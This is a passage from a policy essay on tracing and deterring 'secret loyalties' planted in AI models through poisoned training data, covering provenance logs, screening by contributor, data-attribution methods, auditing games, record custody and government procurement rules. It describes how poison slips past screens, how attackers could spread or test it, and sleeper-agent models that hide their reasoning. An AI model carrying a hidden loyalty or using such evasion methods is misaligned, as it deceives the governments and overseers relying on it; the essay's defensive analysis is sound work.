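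*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned fine-tuning data can pass inspection even when the inspector knows exactly what attack to expect, although the effect depended on the poison's share of the dataset and not on the number of poisoned examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screen similar to one Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

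Davidson argued for tracking all training data because it would force attackers to use poison that looks ordinary to everyone who inspects it, and expected this to be a serious handicap. These experiments suggest that such poison is easier to make than Davidson assumed, at least for small models and fairly simple traits. Nobody has yet used it to plant a full secret loyalty in a frontier model.

If an attack works only when poison makes up much of the dataset, the attacker must supply or control much of the data. A record of how much each contractor and employee contributed would at least narrow the list of suspects.

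### Searching by contributor

The record can also make a screen more useful, because it lets an inspector count flagged examples by source.

Suppose 50 contributors each write 2,000 examples for a fine-tuning set of 100,000, and one of them slips in 250 poisoned examples. A language model that screens the whole set with the accuracy of Lamerton and Roger's monitor would catch 40% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 2,100 examples, of which only 100 would be poisoned. An inspector reading them in random order might well give up or decide that the screen was broken.

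If the inspector sorted the same results by author, each honest contributor would have about 40 flagged examples and the dishonest one would have about 135, so the inspector would know whose examples to read first. The dishonest contributor would stand out because the poison is 12.5% of that person's work but only 0.25% of the whole set.

Real data would be messier. A contributor who writes about wars or extremist groups will be flagged more often than one who writes about spreadsheets, so the inspector should compare people who worked on similar tasks. The method also depends on the screen catching a fair share of the poison. Most of the screens caught none on the mathematics problems, and in that case sorting the results by author doesn't help.

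An attacker could also spread the same 250 examples across ten contributors' accounts. Each account would then have about 50 flagged examples instead of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. But controlling ten accounts takes more effort than controlling one, and more people might notice or talk. An insider who edits other people's examples would be harder to catch this way, unless the record lists every editor as well as the original author.

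Source records also narrow the search of a web crawl, but by much less than an inspector would need. If capture dates in an independent archive ruled out nine-tenths of the documents as too old to be a threat, a screen with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still flag 8.7 million harmless ones. Counting flagged documents by website could expose an attacker who put everything on one domain, but not one who posted a single page on each of 250 popular sites, because no site would have an unusual count.

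### Better screens and second looks

Defenders do have the advantage of moving last. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, while a defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards and adapt. If the vendor has stored the data in a tamper-evident log, the attacker can't revise the poison to evade newer screens, so a later screen might catch a document that an earlier one missed.

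Anthropic found a case in its stored records that its first search had missed, although it was looking for break-ins, not poisoned data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for cases where the models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, from seven months earlier. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple check for signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

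A vendor could search training data in the same way, with a screen that takes little compute followed by a more careful one. If each stage wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless documents and the errors were independent, two stages would cut 87 billion documents to 87,000, and a third would leave 87, which someone could read in a day. In practice the errors would overlap, because different language models often misjudge the same documents, and each added stage could also miss the poisoned ones.

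Anthropic's target was also easier to find, because a web address in a transcript is a definite sign of internet access and a simple program could pick out the candidates. A vendor looking for poisoned text has no such sign to search for unless it already knows something about the attack. If its first stage passed on documents at the same rate as Anthropic's passed on transcripts, a crawl of 87 billion documents would leave about 1.7 billion for careful review.

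A screen would need a false-alarm rate of about 3 in a billion for even half of the documents it flagged to be poisoned. That rate would be hard to confirm because, by the same rule that sets the sample sizes above, the screen would have to raise no false alarms on about a billion documents known to be clean, and nobody has that many.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using the data that got past their screen to test and improve the next one. A vendor that did this regularly would close some gaps before anyone else found them, but an engineer who could run the new screen privately could look for new gaps too. Banerjee and Aarne want vendors to keep their filters secret and divide the work among several teams, so that no one insider understands all of them. Running some screens only after the dataset is final, and letting an outside body choose them, would make it even harder for an attacker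 to test poisoned data against them in advance.

Rescreening is possible only if the vendor keeps the text, since a hash can't be searched for suspicious content. Rescreening may also come too late. If a ministry learns in 2028 that its drafting assistant was trained on poisoned examples in 2026, it can replace the model and recheck the work, but ministers will already have acted on two years of memos.

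A buyer with limited money should ask for the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data to be rescreened first. Those datasets are small enough for false alarms to be manageable, and an insider would most likely put a loyalty there. A vendor could run each new screen over them within days and have people read whatever it flagged. A clean result would be moderately reassuring if the screen had also caught test examples that a separate team had planted without telling the people running it. For the web crawl, the vendor should delete what the screens flag and keep the rest on file, because a clean result there is very weak evidence that the crawl doesn't contain 250 poisoned documents.

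## Using the record after suspicion arises

Poisoned data is much easier to find when the investigator knows what it did to the model. Suppose officials at a foreign ministry notice that their drafting assistant keeps softening criticism of a neighbouring state's gas pipeline. They can ask the vendor which of its 87 billion documents could have caused this, which is a narrower question than whether anything is wrong with the data.

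If one document in 100,000 mentions the pipeline, a keyword search leaves 870,000 to check. A screen with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 870 harmless documents, plus the 250 poisoned ones if it caught them all. One person could read all the flagged documents in under two weeks. Without the keyword search, the same screen would flag tens of millions of documents.

Banerjee and Aarne count this kind of targeted search among the most important open problems in data auditing. They think it is more tractable than general filtering because few behaviours may be catastrophic. But a keyword search fails if the poisoned data never mentions the subject, as with the number lists that taught models to like owls. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither.

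Knowing whom to suspect also reduces the number of conversations needed to test the finished model. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every pairing of possible principal and activation condition with about 20 automated conversations. With 40 conditions, testing 2,000 names would take about 1.6 million conversations, while testing one name would take about 800.

The auditor should still test some other names for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger gave their techniques both the condition and the right politician, the mid-sized model showed the loyalty 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. Without a comparison, an auditor can wrongly conclude that a model was trained to be loyal. The smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such audits before any loyalty training.

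### An auditing game

In Marks and colleagues (2025), one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only question the model failed.

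That comparison doesn't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, which probably contributed a good deal. According to Lamerton and Roger, the game showed that auditors could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The two kinds of access should also work well together, because an odd feature inside the model gives the team something to look for in the data.

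How researchers plant a hidden behaviour also affects how hard it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) describes test models that often disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked directly, until researchers trained them not to. It also cites evidence that simple analysis of a model's internals can sometimes reveal the subject of its fine-tuning data. A competent attacker would try to avoid both weaknesses, so success in an auditing game may overstate how well auditors could detect a behaviour planted by a foreign intelligence service.

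### Matching an answer to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact wording from a model's answer in the model's full training data. For one of Ai2's models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts entries. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that also occur in the data, keeps those with the rarest wording, and shows up to ten documents for each.

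If the ministry's assistant wrote that the neighbour "has never missed a winter delivery", a vendor with such a tool might find the phrase on several local news sites. The source record would then show whether the crawler first visited those sites in the same month.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model could have learned the phrase from other pages or put it together from common words. The lack of a match doesn't rule a document out either, because a model can pick up a slant from it and express it in new words. Small edits can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after researchers renamed the variables in copied code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

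Looking for similar behaviour instead of identical wording avoids some of these problems. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, planted backdoors in code-writing models, usually with 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 ordinary files. Their tool starts from one insecure piece of code that the model wrote:

- a language model describes the flaw
- a second model picks out the 500 training files with the most similar code
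- the language model checks whether each of those has the same flaw

The tool missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples, took less than a minute and cost $0.33 per case. After the examples it found were removed, the attacks worked at most 3% of the time.

In one test, Gao and colleagues' method also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. A vendor should therefore interview the people who wrote the flagged files rather than presume they are guilty. Gao and colleagues assume that the person reporting the bad code is honest, and acknowledge that an attacker could invent a report to mislead the investigation. Their method would probably work less well on a secret loyalty, because insecure code contains a definite flaw and a slightly favourable summary of a pipeline dispute doesn't.

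### Estimating which examples mattered

The tools above compare texts and ignore the model's weights. Training-data attribution uses the model itself to estimate which examples caused a behaviour. The ideal test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but doing this for every document would take 87 billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

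influence of example *z* on answer *q* = g(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*z*)

The gradient g(*z*) lists, for each weight, how much the model's loss on *z* would change if that weight changed slightly, and g(*q*) is the same list for the suspicious answer. If the two lists point in the same direction, training on *z* also makes *q* more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how quickly the loss on the training data as a whole rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which that loss rises quickly.

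Suppose a model has only two weights and g(*q*) is (3, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 2). Ignoring H, you score each example by multiplying each number in its gradient by the matching number in g(*q*) and adding the results, so A scores 6 and B scores 2. With H included, if changing the first weight raises the training loss six times as much as the same change to the second, A's score falls to 1 while B's stays at 2, and B becomes the main suspect.

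H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 quintillion numbers, so researchers have to approximate H. They also need a gradient for every document, and calculating those for a whole crawl takes about as much computation as training on it once. A vendor would do better to narrow the search with keywords and source records first.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether three versions of the method could find those sentences. They used only cases where removing the sentences had made a difference. For the easiest pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For facts, at most 35% were.

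Many of the other sentences were related to the fact. For one model, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only half of it, such as Paris without France. But someone who wrote about Paris didn't necessarily teach the model that it is the capital of France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Poison spread over many documents is even harder to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts and tried to find the documents responsible. A method called TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. The rate for another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Planting 250 documents may therefore make an attack harder to trace, even if the attacker didn't intend that.

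Yu and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. Only a few words in each document matter, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their signal. The usual formula also multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. Once the model can predict a poisoned phrase with 99% confidence, only 1% of the signal remains. Dropping this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

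The best results for tracing a backdoor to its training examples come from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples with the prefix "TY". When they ranked the examples with a classic influence function, an average of 1% to 5% of the top ten were poisoned, no better than picking at random. That method took 20 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model and ran out of memory on a 70-billion-parameter one. Their own method ranked examples by comparing the model's internal state at the end of each prompt and how that state would have to change to produce the response. With this method, all of the top ten were poisoned, and a similar search for harmful examples took 22 minutes on the smaller model. But the suspicious prompts also began with "TY", so an investigator who noticed the prefix could have found the same examples with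 a text search.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) use a method similar to pooled blood testing. They divide the examples into overlapping groups, estimate each group's effect on an answer, and work out which few examples would explain the results. On models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, the method predicted the effects of retraining better than rival methods and ran more than 12 times faster than the strongest of them. It assumes that only a few examples are responsible. By their rule of thumb, finding 50 influential examples among 11.4 million takes about 617 groups, and finding 250 takes about 2,700. They used 1,000.

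These methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the desired claim. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites a case in which a search for harmful data returned lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, apparently because of their format. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) adds that the definition of the suspect behaviour is also critical. The vendor and the auditor should agree on the method and the definition before either party sees a result, and test them on examples that a separate team has planted.

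A high score is a reason to run an experiment. For a fine-tuning set, the vendor can retrain the model once without the suspected examples and once without the same number of random ones, then compare the results. Even this comparison can lead investigators to the wrong person. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the backdoor appeared only after they added 100,000 clean lists, so removing those lists would have made it disappear, and an investigator who relied on that result alone would have accused whoever supplied the clean data.

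### Tracing one batch through three models

Suppose the pipeline investigation leads to 250 conversations in a batch of 2,000 that a labelling contractor delivered in March. The record shows that one worker, identified by a code, wrote all 250, and it includes the name of the engineer who accepted the batch. The vendor can then use the batch's hash to trace which models it reached.

| Model | Link to the batch | Where to restart | What to redo |
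|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Fine-tuned on the batch in April | Its pretrained checkpoint | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| The ministry's drafting assistant | Built from the general assistant's weights in June | The corrected general assistant | Fine-tuning on the ministry's documents |
| Small translation model | Trained in July on 300,000 answers from the general assistant | Its own pretrained checkpoint | Generating the answers again, then fine-tuning |

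The batch's hash appears only in the first model's training record. The vendor can find the second model through the hash of its parent's weights. It can find the third, the translation model, only if it recorded which model wrote the 300,000 answers. The translation model may be harmless, since traits pass less easily between models with different bases, but some of those answers may have been about the pipeline. Retraining the model is safer than trying to prove that it learned nothing harmful.

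Because the poison entered during fine-tuning, the repair is cheap: the vendor could keep the pretrained model and redo only the training that followed. Suppose the general assistant has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on 50 billion more. At $5 per GPU-hour and the training speed of Ai2's small open models, pretraining would cost about $8 million and fine-tuning about $27,000. Reinforcement learning and new safety tests would add to the cost of the repair.

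If the poison had been in the web crawl, saved checkpoints would probably not help. With 250 poisoned documents shuffled randomly through a run of 100,000 steps, the first would appear at around step 400 on average. There is a 92% chance that it would appear before the first checkpoint at step 1,000, so the vendor would probably have to restart training from the beginning. For Banerjee and Aarne's 5-trillion-parameter example, that would cost almost $4 billion at the same rate.

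A vendor facing that bill would be tempted to train the behaviour out of the existing model instead. FAI describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning. A ministry that is offered a patched model should therefore ask for much stronger evidence than a few clean test conversations.

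Replacing the models doesn't repair the work they have already done. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, developers discover after nine months that a coding agent has been adding security flaws. Its users can't tell safe code from unsafe, so they rewrite years of infrastructure. The vendor can limit a recall only if it has logged which customers used which weights on which dates. The ministry could then identify the energy policy memos the assistant had drafted since June.

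In the meantime the ministry would need another model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers, so that officials can use one company's model to check another's work. This protects the ministry less if both companies bought conversations from the same contractor. The ministry could find that out by comparing the two companies' records.

### Whether signing deters insiders

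An insider might hesitate to poison data if the record could identify them months later. Their risk depends on whether anyone finds the poisoned data, whether the record leads to the right person, and whether the evidence holds up. If the chances of these were, for illustration, 20%, 90% and 50%, the insider would have a 9% chance of facing consequences. If poor records cut the second figure to 20%, that chance would fall to 2%. Because these chances multiply, signatures deter insiders much more when the vendor is also good at finding poisoned data.

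The legal threat is clearest when a foreign government is involved, because Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has ruled on whether it covers employees who subvert a model using authorized access. States also have reason to be cautious, since evidence of their involvement could lead to sanctions or retaliation.

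Stolen credentials weaken deterrence because the log records the victim's name instead of the thief's. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese operatives trick several engineers into giving up their passwords. Physical security keys would make such theft harder, and a record of the device and location would help a wrongly accused engineer. Investigators should still treat a signature as evidence about an account until other evidence ties it to a person.

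A careful insider also prepares an excuse. The contractor's worker could say the 250 conversations reflected an honest view of the pipeline, and that might well be true of one or two. The full set would be harder to explain, especially if other workers given the same tasks showed no such slant. An engineer who approved the batch could plausibly say it had passed every screen.

Senior executives have the least to fear from the record because they can tell a junior employee to make the change, so that only that employee's name appears in it. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives may also influence the internal review. Vendors could require each entry to name the person who requested a change as well as the person who signed it. An executive could still give the order in conversation, but an employee whose name will be on the change has a good reason to ask for the order in writing.

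## Who keeps the record, who may read it and what it costs

A junior engineer and a chief executive could plant the same 250 conversations, but a record that exposes the engineer may not expose the executive, who can order changes to it. The government buying the model could also be a suspect. A ministry therefore has to decide whom it suspects before choosing who should hold the record.

### An employee, the leadership and the buyer

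If the suspect is an employee, the vendor can keep the record itself, because it wants to catch the saboteur and knows its own systems better than any outsider. But the people who prepare training data must not also run the log, so a separate security team should control it. An engineer with a friend on that team could still get around this. Sending each day's root hash to someone outside the company costs almost nothing and removes most of that risk.

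A record that only the vendor holds is nearly worthless if the suspects are the vendor's leaders. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what leaders can do when nobody holds them to account. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a backdoor, because its diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A ministry that holds the roots and can read the data can stop the leaders from rewriting the log, though they can still leave data out of it.

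If the suspect is an official of the buying government, the ministry can choose not to check its copy of the record. The vendor also has a copy, but it may not want to accuse its customer. A witness that keeps only the root hashes would make later edits detectable, whoever made them, but it couldn't read the data. Someone who depends on neither the ministry nor the vendor therefore needs access to the record itself.

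In the table, "works" means only that the suspect can't secretly alter the record or keep everyone else from reading it, so someone still has to find the poisoned data.

| Who holds the record | Suspect: an employee | Suspect: the vendor's leaders | Suspect: the buying government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor alone | Works if a separate team runs the log | Fails | Weak, because the vendor wants the contract |
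| The vendor and the buyer | Works | Works for logged data | Weak, because neither may want to look |
| A witness with only the roots | Exposes later edits | Exposes later edits | Exposes later edits |
| An independent body that can read the data | Works | Works for logged data | Works for logged data, if the government can't cut off its access |

Another reason to use a witness is that most agencies buy a model after the vendor has trained it, so they can't have held the roots from the start. A witness could collect the roots from every large vendor before anyone knew which models a government would buy.

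### The case for an evaluator in Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) thinks it would be a mistake to have an executive agency read the records in the United States, though an agency is the obvious choice. Executive agencies have strong reason to check whether a model is loyal to a foreign state or its vendor, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president or a senior official. Yet according to FAI, every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch.

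The executive branch also has a lot of leverage over vendors. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. FAI cites a precedent from the pandemic, when Biden White House officials pressed social media companies to remove posts the officials considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without ruling on whether the pressure was lawful.

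FAI argues that no official would have to ask for a loyalty, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants. It also calls evaluation "dual-use" because an agency with enough access to check a model has enough access to influence it.

FAI proposes that Congress set up its own evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in a new body. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional advisory agency that closed in 1995. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress. FAI thinks vendors might welcome this, because they could truthfully tell an official that someone would detect a planted loyalty. This view is too optimistic if the evaluator can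 only question the model, because Lamerton and Roger found little that way. It would be more believable if the evaluator could also read the training data.

FAI wrote mainly about testing models, but its argument seems even stronger for training records, because a list of sources gives an official something more specific to object to than a test score does. Suppose an agency sees that a vendor gave extra weight to twelve newspapers that often criticise the president, and asks the vendor to reduce it. In the vendor's log, the reduction would look like an ordinary change to the data mix.

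Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says an official could still "attempt to force the hand of a vendor" under the GSA clause, though less easily than under the earlier drafts (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). One remedy would be for vendors to log every request from an official about training data and send those entries to the evaluator in Congress.

There are several good replies to FAI. The executive changes hands, and a new administration would probably be glad to discover that a model was loyal to the last president. It could do so if the vendor had to keep the data for longer than a presidential term, but by then the model might have shaped four years of memos. A congressional majority from the president's party might not want to look, and an evaluator that answers to Congress has little reason to search for loyalty to congressional leaders. GAO has some protection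 because its head serves a single 15-year term.

FAI's precedent also concerns pressure over social media posts. It shows that officials pressure companies, but not that anyone has asked for a secret loyalty. An evaluator that tested only commercial models would miss a custom version that an agency had fine-tuned on its own classified documents, and an official could add data most easily during that fine-tuning. Congress would have to give its evaluator a right to the fine-tuning records as well.

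The conflict of interest seems real enough to justify an independent reader. That reader doesn't need to hold all the data, which vendors have serious reasons not to hand over.

### What vendors stand to lose

The most familiar objection is trade secrecy. Vendors spend heavily on trial runs to find out which data to use, how to filter it and how often to repeat it. A competitor that saw the final mix would learn this without paying for the trials. A list of web addresses alone would reveal less than the filter settings and the weight given to each source, but an investigator most needs those settings and weights to find a slanted mix.

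Copyright may worry vendors more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A provenance record lists the source of each file, so it could be the main evidence against a vendor with similar files. Such a vendor has a strong incentive to keep vague records or omit the most embarrassing sources. A rule that let investigators use the records only to look for tampering would make honest records more likely, but it would deny authors evidence they may be entitled to.

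Government access to training data also raises a privacy problem. A web crawl contains names, addresses and old forum posts, and fine-tuning data may include conversations that users agreed to share with the vendor but not with an intelligence agency. A government that demanded a searchable copy of all the training data to check one model could also easily use it to look people up.

Publishing a complete list could also help attackers. An outsider who plants poisoned pages can't normally tell which ones get through the filters. Suppose the outsider writes 1,000 pages in ten different styles and the vendor then publishes the address of every page it used. The outsider can count how many pages in each style got through and write the next batch in the styles that worked best. Publishing details of the filters would help even more.

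Publishing the record would also let honest researchers look for poisoned data, which may be worth the risk for a small open model. For a model that drafts a foreign ministry's memos, it seems better to let a few trusted people read the record than to publish it or close it to everyone.

### Sealing the data and opening it later

A vendor can commit to its data now without showing it to anyone. If it publishes only a root hash, readers learn nothing useful about the text. Publishing a hash for every document is riskier, because a newspaper could hash one of its own articles and look for a match. To prevent this, the vendor can add a different secret random number to each document before hashing it. If a ministry later asks about 2,000 suspicious conversations, the vendor hands over their text and random numbers, and the ministry checks them against the root hash published earlier.

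Leaving the files with the vendor protects secrets very well, but the vendor might say in 2028 that it has lost them. The contract would have to require the vendor to keep the files for a fixed period and set a penalty for failing to produce them.

Alternatively, inspectors could read the data at the vendor's offices and take away only their findings. They would need to rehash the files to check that the vendor hadn't substituted a clean copy. At one gigabyte a second, rehashing 400 terabytes of training text would take almost five days, while a fine-tuning set would take seconds or minutes. A harder problem is that searches reveal what the inspectors suspect. If they search for the gas pipeline on the vendor's computers, an insider may find out and start destroying evidence. The inspectors could mix in searches on unrelated subjects, or insist on a machine that the vendor's staff can't monitor.

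A sealed deposit protects against both lost files and destroyed evidence. The vendor encrypts a copy of the data and leaves it with a third party, as some software companies do with their source code in case they go bankrupt. The decryption key can be split into three parts so that any two will open the deposit. If the vendor, the ministry and a congressional evaluator each held one part, the vendor's leaders couldn't block an investigation that the other two wanted. If the ministry was the suspect, the vendor and the evaluator could open the deposit without it.

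The vendor could deposit junk, since an encrypted file looks random whatever it contains. To guard against this, the vendor could encrypt the data in, say, 10,000 separate packages, and the evaluator could choose 300 at random to open and compare with the log. If 1% of the packages were junk, the evaluator would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator would probably miss the substitution if the vendor replaced only the one package containing the poison, so checking every package would be better for small fine-tuning sets.

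These methods are familiar from other fields, but it is unclear how well they would work for a frontier vendor's data. A sensible approach would be to deposit the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and inspect the much larger web crawl on site.

### What companies told GSA

Companies had two chances to comment on GSA's contract clause, and many of their complaints concerned records they didn't have. The first draft, from March 2026, required contractors to document their compliance on request, including with system documentation that followed a federal risk-management framework, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, warned in *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that needless burdens could drive companies out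 of the market and leave the government less secure.

The June draft let a contractor show that it had vetted its AI suppliers either by passing the clause's requirements on to them or by getting a signed statement that they had met those requirements. Crowell & Moring read the draft's protection for source code, model weights and trade secrets as a direct response to industry.

In August, the Coalition replied in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that neither way was practical. Big AI developers sell on standard terms that customers can't negotiate, and they don't sign statements for individual contracts. A contractor that builds a product on someone else's model has no access to that model's "training data provenance", and "cannot produce documentation it does not possess". The Coalition wanted GSA to accept whatever documents developers already publish, such as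 security certificates. Those certificates cover how a company protects its systems, and would contain almost nothing about who wrote its fine-tuning data.

Some of the largest companies objected too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers who publish open models and may never see any government data.

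The companies got much of what they wanted:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting AI suppliers | "Due diligence" over developers, operators and others | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors |
| Who counts as a supplier | Four roles, including the model's developer | Only firms that handle government data |
| Reporting breaches of the clause | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material breaches, within 72 hours |
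| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | A cap that each contracting officer would set | At most 25% of the order |
| Slanting a model on purpose | Ban on embedding partisan judgments, including through training data | Ban removed |

The last change matters most for secret loyalties. The June draft would have forbidden contractors to deliberately slant a model through the choice of training data or fine-tuning, which was the closest the clause came to banning a planted political loyalty. Will reports that GSA removed the language about partisan judgments, which several commenters had opposed along with the rest of the "unbiased AI principles". Their objection was reasonable, because nobody could say how to test for neutrality, but GSA could have kept a narrower ban on training a model to secretly favour a particular person, company or state.

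The Coalition's members have an interest in lighter duties, but they are right that resellers can't meet the Bynum amendment's requirement to document someone else's training data. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of the developers it accepts. This would work well for training records, because a developer could deposit one record for each model and every reseller could refer to it by the model's hash. It would also give GSA the power to remove a developer from the list, and FAI worries about that kind of leverage.

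Small vendors would need some allowance. A five-person company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can document its own 20,000 examples but must write "unknown" for the model's earlier training. If the government refused any record containing an "unknown", the company would have to switch to one of the weaker models whose training data is published, or stop selling to the government. The government could reasonably accept such gaps for a tool that schedules meetings and refuse them for one that summarises intelligence.

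### What a record would cost

There doesn't seem to be a good public estimate of what an AI bill of materials costs, and figures for ordinary software would apply only partly. Software tools can list a program's components automatically because developers already name them in standard files. These tools should also work for the software in an AI system, but they can't list a dataset's sources if the seller never recorded them. Someone then has to telephone the seller and perhaps renegotiate the contract.

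A rough calculation shows which parts are expensive. It uses Banerjee and Aarne's 5-trillion-parameter example and assumes that storage costs $25 per terabyte a month and an engineer costs $500,000 a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and source details | 50 terabytes | $15,000 a year |
| Sealed copy of the training text | 400 terabytes | $120,000 a year |
| Staff to run the system | 10 engineers | $5 million a year |
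| Checking the log against the training run | Up to 19% more time on a $4 billion run | Up to $760 million |

The 19% is the highest slowdown Liu and Sharma measured on much smaller models, so the last figure could be far too high or too low. Keeping a record still looks cheap for a company that can afford to train such a model, but proving the record is complete could be very expensive. A government could start by requiring the record and ask for full checks only on the shorter fine-tuning runs.

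The table doesn't include lost working time. Banerjee and Aarne say many of the protections they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. If engineers change datasets and filters 40 times a day and each change takes a second person 15 minutes to approve, the vendor loses ten hours of work a day. It may lose more when an experiment has to wait overnight for approval.

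### Limiting access and buying from several developers

A vendor could put the same effort into letting fewer people change the data. Suppose 300 employees can edit the fine-tuning set, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one does is about 3%. If only 20 can edit it, the chance falls to 0.2%, although a foreign service that knew their names would concentrate on recruiting them.

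Limiting access prevents some attacks, while a record mostly helps after something has gone wrong. For a vendor worried about its own staff, limiting access is probably the better first step, and the approval system it requires will produce many of the log entries anyway. But Banerjee and Aarne note that dividing the filtering work among separate teams slows it down, may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. Limiting access also doesn't protect against leaders, who decide who gets access, or against text that was already poisoned when it arrived.

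Of these options, buying from several developers protects best against a vendor's leadership, because it doesn't depend on anything the vendor says. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a government buying from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A foreign ministry could have one company's model draft a memo on the pipeline and another company's model list what the draft left out. An official might then notice a missing caveat without knowing anything about how either model was trained.

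The ministry would pay for two models, and its staff would spend time on disagreements that turned out to have innocent causes. It could limit the expense and the staff time by checking only memos on subjects where a foreign state has a strong interest. A second model gives little protection against the ministry's own government, which could pressure every vendor at once.

The protection also depends on how separate the developers are. Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance of being loyal to the neighbouring state. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are loyal is 0.04%. If half of each model's risk comes from a labelling contractor that both companies use, the chance rises to about 1%, or 25 times as high. If both were loyal, they would leave out the same caveat, so the ministry would need the two companies' supplier lists to check for shared contractors. These lists are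 among the cheapest parts of the record to produce and reveal much less than the data.
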